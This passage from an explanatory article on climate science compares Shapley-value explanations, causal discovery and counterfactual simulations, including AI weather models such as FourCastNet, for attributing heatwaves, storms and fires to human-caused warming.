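With the correct diagram, causal and asymmetric Shapley values differ only in how they assign 0.8 degrees of warming. This heat came from soil that the high had dried, so it required both the high and the dry soil. Causal Shapley values split it equally between the two, while asymmetric ones give all of it to the high. Removing the high would cool the air by 4.0 degrees, which matches its asymmetric score. Removing the dryness would cool it by 1.0, which matches the soil's marginal score. No single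 row gives both effects, because their sum of 5.0 degrees counts the shared 0.8 twice.

The last two rows use the same data and model, but assuming the wrong direction for one arrow raises the soil's causal score from 0.6 to 2.6. The records of dryness and pressure fit either direction equally well, so the researcher has to know the direction from another source.

Heskes and colleagues argue that people naturally compare an event with what is normal in its context. Their example is a bike-rental service on two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter. If the model predicts rentals from temperature alone, the marginal Shapley values are the same for both days, even though 13°C is cool for the autumn day and mild for the winter one. Causal Shapley values can reflect this difference because they account for the season's effect on temperature.

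They also find weaknesses in asymmetric values. The version that Frye and colleagues use can't distinguish two inputs that affect each other from two that only share a hidden cause, so it may give credit to an input with no influence. Its scores can also change when someone adds an arrow that represents no effect. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two independent sensors is on. Each sensor normally gets a score of 1/4 for an alarm, but declaring that the first comes before the second changes the scores to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

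Neither repair fixes the original problem. If the model receives only soil dryness, the diagram has no other inputs to connect, and causal Shapley values still attribute all 4.2 degrees to the soil. Causal Shapley values account for how inputs affect each other and, through each other, the prediction, but they assume the model has the right relationship between the inputs and the weather.

### Searching for causes in time series

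Causal discovery is an attempt to infer the causal diagram from data instead of assuming it. A typical method for time series starts with every possible link from an earlier value of one quantity to a later value of another. It then tests whether each linked pair is still associated when the other quantities are held fixed, and deletes the link if it isn't. The order in time determines the direction of the remaining links.

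In the version of the soil example where dry soil has no effect, dryness and temperature have a correlation of about 0.89. The correlation disappears among days with an equally strong high, so the method correctly deletes the link. Without pressure data, the researcher can't compare such days, and the false link stays. Many methods therefore assume that the data include all common causes. They also need measurements frequent enough to show what came first. If soil and air both respond to the high within hours, weekly averages won't show the order.

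Materia, García and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial intelligence for climate prediction of extremes* that researchers have tried both causal discovery and explainable AI to understand what makes extremes predictable weeks to decades ahead, although SHAP remains the main tool for interpreting models in climate science. Materia and colleagues estimate that predictions at those timescales have 10 to 100 times less independent training data than weather forecasts. Each additional quantity that a method holds fixed further reduces the number of comparable cases.

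Camps-Valls and colleagues explain that the most common causal methods can't be applied directly to extremes, because the methods assume roughly normally distributed data with only mild outliers, and because quantities may depend on each other differently in extreme conditions. In the flood model, for example, soil moisture matters only once the total passes the threshold, so a method that fits one relationship to all days would describe both ordinary days and floods poorly.

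Some newer methods look for causal structure specifically among extreme values, and researchers have applied them to river flow. Rivers are a good place to start because water flows downstream, so the direction of many causal links is known in advance. Fewer of these directions are known for heatwaves. Camps-Valls and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about where an extreme comes from can lead to a wrong causal diagram, and then to wrong decisions.

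Causal discovery makes more of its assumptions explicit than a SHAP ranking does, which is an advantage, but it still depends on them. Someone who doubts that all the common causes were measured also has reason to doubt the causal diagram it produces.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Scientists who use explanation methods can reply that they never expected proof. Mengaldo, in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, argues that explanations are a source of hypotheses. AI models now outperform methods based on existing theory at some scientific tasks, so they may have learned patterns that the theory lacks. An explanation shows which data a model used, and scientists can compare this with what they already know. They learn nothing new if the two match, but a difference gives them something to investigate.

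The best case for using explanations to study causes is that they suggest hypotheses, and this case withstands most of the objections above. A hypothesis can be useful without being true, as long as it is worth testing. A weather map has thousands of cells, and reducing them to a few candidates saves a great deal of work. False leads can help too. A researcher who sees that dry soil gets a high score may ask what dried it and discover the blocking high. Conflict between methods also does less harm, because two explanations that disagree provide two hypotheses to test.

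Mengaldo's conditions are that the explanation must be accurate, reproducible and understandable to scientists, and that the model itself must be causal. The last condition assumes much of what a researcher would want to find out. Mengaldo acknowledges that the patterns a model has learned may be spurious and could mislead scientists.

The risk is present in the paper's own example, an imagined network that predicts heatwaves in Indochina, with an explanation written by ChatGPT. According to the explanation, rising temperatures over the previous two days matter most, high pressure and water vapour matter less, and low rainfall hardly matters. This fits what meteorologists know about the region's heatwaves. But recent warmth may be only an intermediate step, because a lack of rain could have dried the soil weeks earlier and raised the temperatures that the network relies on. The explanation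 would still give rainfall a low score. Mengaldo asks whether the network is really causal and whether a larger map or different variables would change the result, but doesn't answer either question.

The argument also depends on someone running the test, which many applied studies don't do. They treat a match with known physics as confirmation, although a confounded explanation can match it closely too. Dry soil does heat the air, so a meteorologist would find the score of 4.2 degrees plausible and might see no reason to look further.

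A test must also distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. Checking whether dry soil precedes hot days in another decade of records would not be enough, because the blocking highs would still be there and the slope of 2.1 would appear again. Comparing irrigated and unirrigated farmland under the same high would be much better, because the soil would differ while the high stayed the same. If the two areas were otherwise alike, their temperatures would differ by close to half a degree per unit of dryness.

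## Counterfactual simulation as a way to find causes

Climate scientists can't observe an Earth without greenhouse gas emissions the way they can observe unirrigated farmland, so they simulate one. In a counterfactual simulation, they change one factor and compare the outcome with that of a factual run, which uses the factor's real value. Because they set the factor themselves, a confounder such as a blocking high can't create a false effect. The comparison shows the factor's effect in the simulation, but this holds for the real atmosphere only if the simulated atmosphere responds to the change as the real one would.

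### Probability with and without a factor

Event attribution often starts with a class of events, such as summers hotter than some threshold. If $p_1$ is the yearly probability of such an event with the factor and $p_0$ the probability without it, then

$$\text{probability ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0},\qquad \text{attributable fraction} = 1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

If 40 of 1,000 simulated summers with human emissions pass the threshold, compared with 10 of 1,000 without, then $p_1$ is 0.04 and $p_0$ is 0.01, so the probability ratio is 4 and the attributable fraction is 0.75. Of every 40 such summers in today's climate, 30 are additional to those expected without emissions. This doesn't mean emissions caused three-quarters of the heat in each one.

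Tandon (2024) describes an early example in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate website Carbon Brief. Researchers studying Europe's 2003 heatwave counted how often simulations with and without climate change crossed a threshold of 1.6°C. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk, which corresponds to an attributable fraction of at least 0.5.

The method is less reliable for the rarest events. If only one of the 1,000 summers without emissions passes the threshold, a second one would halve the ratio, and if none does, the ratio is infinite. More simulations help, but they take a lot of computing time. An article by Wilkinson describes an algorithm from Amaury Lancelin and colleagues that estimates the properties of rare extremes more efficiently by combining fast AI weather forecasts with a climate model, which still simulates the weather.

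### The same weather in a different climate

In the storyline approach, researchers simulate one particular event, keeping its pattern of winds and pressure but changing the background temperature and moisture to those of a cooler or warmer climate. The result is usually a difference in degrees of temperature or millimetres of rain. Fixing the pattern removes a large source of uncertainty, because scientists understand how emissions warm and moisten the air much better than how they alter the winds. It also means that a storyline can't show whether emissions made the pattern more common.

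The two approaches can seem to contradict each other. Suppose summer temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, warming has raised their average by 1°C, and a heatwave reaches 4°C above the old average. A storyline study attributes 1 of the 4 degrees to warming. But warming has turned a 1-in-260-year event into a 1-in-44-year event, which gives a probability ratio of about 6 and an attributable fraction of 0.83. One newspaper could report that the heatwave was mostly natural and another, using the same facts, that most of its risk was due to humans.

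A change in the weather patterns themselves can separate the answers further. If an event $E$ occurs only under a pattern $C$, then

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac{P_1(C)}{P_0(C)}\times\frac{P_1(E\mid C)}{P_0(E\mid C)}$$

The first ratio compares how often the pattern occurs with and without emissions. The second compares how often the pattern produces the event. In the example with 40 and 10 hot summers, suppose the pattern occurs in 100 of the 1,000 summers in both climates. Then 40% of those summers pass the threshold with emissions and 10% without, so the overall ratio is 4. If emissions also made the pattern four times rarer, only 10 summers would pass the threshold with emissions, and the overall ratio would be 1. A probabilistic study would correctly find no change in risk, and a storyline study would correctly find that emissions had made this heatwave hotter.

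*The need for multi-method extreme event attribution* (Thompson, Ermis and Athanase, 2026) gives a real example. After Storm Boris flooded central Europe in September 2024, one group found that similar pressure patterns had not become more frequent, while another found that they now brought up to 20% more rain. Thompson and colleagues point out that both can be right, because the first result is about how often the pattern occurs and the second is about how much rain it brings.

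### Networks that re-create heatwaves

Storyline simulations with physical climate models need a lot of computing power. *Machine learning–based extreme event attribution* (Trok, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with convolutional networks that take about two hours to train. Each network predicts the daily maximum temperature in one region from the calendar day, the global average temperature over the past year, and maps of soil moisture and of air pressure at several heights.

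The training data were simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from two climate models. For each region, the researchers trained six networks, three on each model's output. Before training, they removed the long-term linear trends from the maps so that the networks would have to learn the effect of warming from the global temperature input.

To study a heatwave, researchers gave the neural networks the observed maps for those days and changed only the global temperature. This method, called partial dependence, shows only what a network has learned. The results are more plausibly causal here because the networks learned from simulations in which human emissions drove most of the warming. That causal knowledge comes from the climate models, so errors in those models can make it wrong.

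| Heatwave | Heat added by warming so far | Further heat if the same weather occurred at 4°C of global warming | Hotter events per year at 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe, August 2003 | 1.43–1.84°C | 5.38–6.33°C | 0.14–0.86 |
| Western Russia, August 2010 | 1.51–2.16°C | 4.19–5.54°C | 0.05–0.11 |
| Western India, March 2022 | 1.20–1.71°C | 2.82–3.98°C | 0.06–0.15 |
| South-central North America, June 2023 | 1.18–1.42°C | 2.65–3.07°C | 0.14–0.60 |

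The ranges show only the spread among the six networks. To estimate frequencies, Trok and colleagues repeated the calculation for every day of the relevant season from 1979 to 2023. With no global warming, none of these days was hotter than the corresponding event for any of the four events, so $p_0$ would be zero and the probability ratio infinite. They attribute this to having only about 4,100 days of weather per season, and advise against using their results to calculate precise ratios.

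The results depend mainly on the time of year, and less on the particular weather pattern than the word "storyline" suggests. In southern Europe, the heat added by 4°C of global warming varied from 3.7°C to 7.6°C with the time of year, while differences in the weather between summer days changed it by at most about 0.7°C. According to a National Academies slide presentation on the work, calendar-day warming accounts for much of the attribution. The networks mostly reproduce the climate models' average warming for the time of year, with a modest adjustment for the weather.

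The estimates broadly agree with earlier studies. For the Russian heatwave, the networks estimated that warming since 1980 added 0.77°C to 1.09°C, compared with about 1.2°C in an earlier study that used a physical model. But errors in climate models could affect both kinds of estimate. Dim Coumou, who coordinated a European research project on AI and extreme events, says in CORDIS's *New AI tools explore the climate change-extreme weather link* that heatwaves in many regions have been increasing faster than climate models projected. In those regions, networks trained on climate models may underestimate how much heat emissions added.

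Trok and colleagues recommend first checking that the networks can reproduce the actual event. Their networks failed this test for the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America. They underestimated its temperature by 4.32°C to 7.15°C and ranked it from 3rd to 60th among four-day periods, although it was the hottest. The researchers therefore advise against using the networks for this event. They suspect that the maps lacked important information, such as the heat that condensing water released upwind in the days before.

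### A range of temperatures for one pattern

The same weather pattern can produce different temperatures, because soil moisture and other conditions also matter. In *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026) trained a network on 90 simulations from one climate model to generate many possible temperature maps for a given pattern. The network receives the pattern, the level of global warming and random numbers that stand for everything else. The training penalises maps that are far from the simulated temperatures but rewards variety among the maps, so the network learns a realistic range.

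The range makes it possible to calculate a probability ratio for a fixed weather pattern. Loer and colleagues estimate that the pattern of the 2003 European heatwave, which produced 29.3°C that year, would produce 30.3°C in 2028 and 32.1°C in 2053. The probability ratios relative to 2003 are 2.1 and 3.2, respectively. These ratios apply only if the pattern occurs, so they can't be compared directly with the "at least doubled" risk from the original study of the 2003 heatwave, which also used a different baseline.

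Trok and colleagues could compare their factual predictions with observations, but had no observations of the counterfactual. Loer and colleagues tested their network against simulations with pre-industrial levels of greenhouse gases, in which a physical climate model was constrained to follow the winds of a factual run. This tests the counterfactual predictions directly, but only within that climate model.

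Researchers can also use such estimates to study deaths. *Increasing risk of mass human heat mortality if historical weather patterns recur* projects that if the weather of August 2003 returned at 1.5°C of global warming, the heat would kill an additional 17,800 people in Europe within a week, rising to 32,000 at 3°C.

### Forecasting the event in a cooler world

Forecast-based attribution uses a weather model to forecast the event twice, once from the observed starting conditions and once from conditions altered to resemble a climate without human influence. In physical models, researchers can also lower the concentration of greenhouse gases for the second forecast. A forecast that starts two days before the event stays close to the actual weather, so it mainly shows a change in intensity. One that starts earlier can diverge more from the actual weather, so it can also show a change in likelihood.

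Leach, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* that forecast-based attribution can combine the storyline and probabilistic approaches. They used a physical forecast model to study the 2021 heatwave and estimated that the likelihood of such an event doubles every 20 years (range 10 to 50) at the current rate of warming. Thompson and colleagues compare the results for this heatwave with those of other methods.

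| Method | Cooling in the counterfactual | Change in likelihood | Change in intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic, from past weather data | 1.2°C | 150 times more likely | 2°C hotter |
| Forecast-based, physical model | 1.25°C | 8 times more likely | 1.3°C hotter |
| Re-simulation with a regional model | 0.8°C | Not estimated | 0.8–1°C hotter |

The gap between 150 and 8 is harder to explain than the one for Storm Boris, because both studies estimated how the likelihood of the same temperatures in the same area had changed. Part of the gap could arise because the forecasts started from the weather of June 2021, while the probabilistic study included all kinds of weather. But the probabilistic study also found the event virtually impossible in a pre-industrial climate, and a ratio is very uncertain when its denominator is close to zero. The figure of 150 is therefore an unreliable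 estimate of how much emissions changed the risk, although the finding that they increased it is convincing.

*Forecast attribution reveals enhanced heat mortality from climate change* uses the same method to attribute 11% to 15% of the deaths in British Columbia during the heatwave to climate change. The estimate varies with how closely the forecasts followed the actual atmosphere.

### Running AI weather models without human warming

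Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and colleagues (2024), in *AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events*, ran counterfactual forecasts with FourCastNet-v2, an AI model that can produce a year of global forecasts in 13 minutes on a single chip. They used ten climate models to estimate the human contribution, taking it as the difference between the average climates of 1980–2014 and 1850–1900. They subtracted this from the starting temperature and moisture, left the starting winds unchanged, and adjusted the heights of the pressure levels to fit the cooler air.

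For the Iberian heatwave of August 2018, the factual forecasts were about 1.5°C hotter than the counterfactual ones, in line with earlier work. For Hurricane Florence in September 2018, the human contribution lowered the central pressure by 2 to 3 hectopascals (hPa) and strengthened the winds near the eye by 2 to 4 metres per second. For Storm Ciarán in 2023, the pressure drop was only about 1 hPa and was not statistically significant. The effect on Ciarán's winds took a day or two to appear and vanished in forecasts longer than about four days, probably because the model could not predict the storm's formation that far ahead.

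For Florence, the factual forecasts underestimated the storm's strength by 10 to 20 hPa, an error much larger than the effect the researchers were measuring. The error cancels out if it is the same in the factual and counterfactual runs, but a model that can't represent the core of a hurricane may also simulate the core's response to warming incorrectly. The researchers say that the influence of such errors on attribution needs more study.

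*Forecast-based Attribution of Climate Change Signals in High-Impact Extratropical Cyclones* (Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and García-Herrera, 2026) later compared four AI models on Ciarán and on Storm Claudia, which struck in November 2025. All four predicted the large-scale development of both storms well. Every model showed that human influence had added moisture, but their estimates of its effect on the winds differed more. A forecaster could reasonably rely on the moisture result, which also follows from basic physics because warmer air can hold more water vapour, but the effect on the winds is less certain.

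### What the counterfactual changes

Every counterfactual simulation holds some conditions fixed, and the result depends on which ones. Suppose warming adds 1 degree to a heatwave directly and another half a degree by drying the soil. A simulation that cools the air but keeps today's dry soil will show a warming effect of 1 degree, while one that also restores the soil moisture will show 1.5. Choosing what to hold fixed is similar to choosing a baseline in an attribution method, except that researchers usually list the fields they have altered in a simulation.

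FourCastNet-v2 doesn't take sea-surface temperature as an input, so Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues could not cool the ocean in their simulations and call their result a partial attribution. *Using AI-driven weather prediction models for attribution of extreme events* (Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and colleagues, 2025) later estimated the role of the sea surface in several heatwaves, using a model that combines AI with physical equations. Thompson and colleagues warn that forecast-based attribution in general may underestimate the effect of warming because it doesn't alter every part of the climate system.

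The definition of a world without human influence also varies. Thompson and colleagues report that some groups treat the pre-industrial climate as 1.3°C cooler than today's and others as 1.5°C cooler. If a heatwave's temperature rises in proportion to global warming, this difference alone changes the estimated human effect on its temperature by about 15%.

The altered conditions can also be off-manifold. Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues subtracted a smooth monthly average from the weather of a particular day, and the difference between their two heatwave forecasts grew markedly in the first six-hour step. They suggest the model needed this time to adjust to the altered conditions. A physical model also has to adjust, but its equations limit how it does so, while an AI model has only its learned responses, which can be unphysical, as with GraphCast's exaggerated sensitivity to humidity.

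Land feedbacks are another weak point. *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used NeuralGCM, a partly physics-based model, to simulate the 2021 heatwave in a mid-century climate. The model reproduced the actual event accurately and ran stably in the warmer climate. But it underestimated the additional heat compared with a physical climate model, because it lacks the feedbacks through which land amplifies warming. Simulating the actual event accurately is therefore not enough to validate the counterfactual.

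Researchers can also change factors other than global warming. PreventionWeb describes a 2026 AI framework that disturbs one region at a time to locate a heatwave's drivers. This is closer to answering the questions people hope a saliency map will answer, and it has the advantage of following the disturbance through a full forecast. But the results describe only the forecast model until someone confirms them with a physical model.

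### Equally accurate models that disagree about the cause

Counterfactuals from AI can conflict as badly as explanations do. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested this with records of 17,910 fire days in California from 2003 to 2020. They trained five models, and combined them into a sixth, to predict whether a fire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. They replaced the observed conditions with pre-industrial ones and compared the predicted probabilities.

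The models predicted extreme growth about equally well. Yet on 66.58% of the extreme days, at least one model showed climate change raising the risk and another showed it lowering the risk. On a typical extreme day, the highest probability ratio from any model was 4.66 times the lowest. These models learned from observed fires, not from simulations with and without emissions, so confounding could affect their results too.

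The results for all the fires together varied much less between models. In every model, climate change had increased the overall risk, and the highest ratio was only 1.18 times the lowest. Chou and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming accounts for 17.5% of the current risk of extreme growth, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.7% to 27.0%. They recommend reporting such totals instead of results for single days, and warn that the two sides in a lawsuit over one fire could each choose a model that suits them.

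They also generated artificial data in which they knew the true effect of climate change. A common measure of how well a model separates extreme days from others barely helped to identify the models with accurate attributions; its typical correlation with accuracy was 0.19. Calibration, which is whether events predicted at 10% happen about 10% of the time, was much better at 0.76. This makes sense because a probability ratio needs correct probabilities, while a model can rank days perfectly with probabilities that are all twice as high as they should be. But for a much warmer climate at the end of the century, the correlation for calibration fell to 0.36.

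### Weather without precedent

The drop in that correlation is part of a wider problem. AI models learn from past weather, but people most want attribution after record-breaking events, and a counterfactual may involve a climate that is absent from the training data.

The most direct test is to remove extreme events from the training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) did this with an earlier version of FourCastNet. "Gray swans" are physically possible events with no precedent in the data. The researchers retrained the model without any cyclones of Category 3 or above, then tested it on Category 5 storms. The model forecast ordinary weather as well as before but failed on the strongest storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. The University of Chicago summarised the finding in *AI is good at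 weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*, saying that neural networks cannot forecast events beyond their training data.

When the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model retained some skill there because it could learn from storms elsewhere. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that they reached a similar conclusion about the rainfall that flooded Dubai in 2024. GraphCast forecast the storm eight days ahead, although it brought twice as much rain as any in the model's training data for that region. Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, called the finding encouraging and unexpected.

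A later article from the university's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, is compatible with the first, though it seems to contradict it. This is because the Dubai storm was unprecedented in its region, but similar events had occurred elsewhere. A storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979 would be a harder test.

In a broader comparison, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found that the leading physical model forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models did. It also reviews earlier evidence that AI models track cyclones well but underestimate the intensity of the strongest ones. The AI models it tested are now a few years old, and newer ones forecast hurricanes much better, so the size of the gap may have changed. Better hurricane forecasts don't show that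 the newer models can extrapolate, because they have many past hurricanes to learn from.

For attribution, removing past warming is probably safer than adding future warming. Chou and colleagues found that present-day fire conditions differed much less from pre-industrial ones than from those projected for the end of the century, and that their models' calibration got worse on hotter days. But if a model underestimates a record-breaking event in today's climate, $p_1$ is already wrong, and choosing a counterfactual close to the present can't correct it.

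Developers could test this by retraining AI weather models without iconic events, such as the heatwaves of 2003 and 2021, and checking whether the models can still forecast them. Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues partly addressed the problem by choosing events from 2018 onwards, after FourCastNet-v2's training period, but that period still included the 2003 heatwave. Passing the test would show only that a model can forecast events as they happened. To test how it responds when warming is removed, researchers would have to remove the same warming in a physical model and compare the two counterfactuals.
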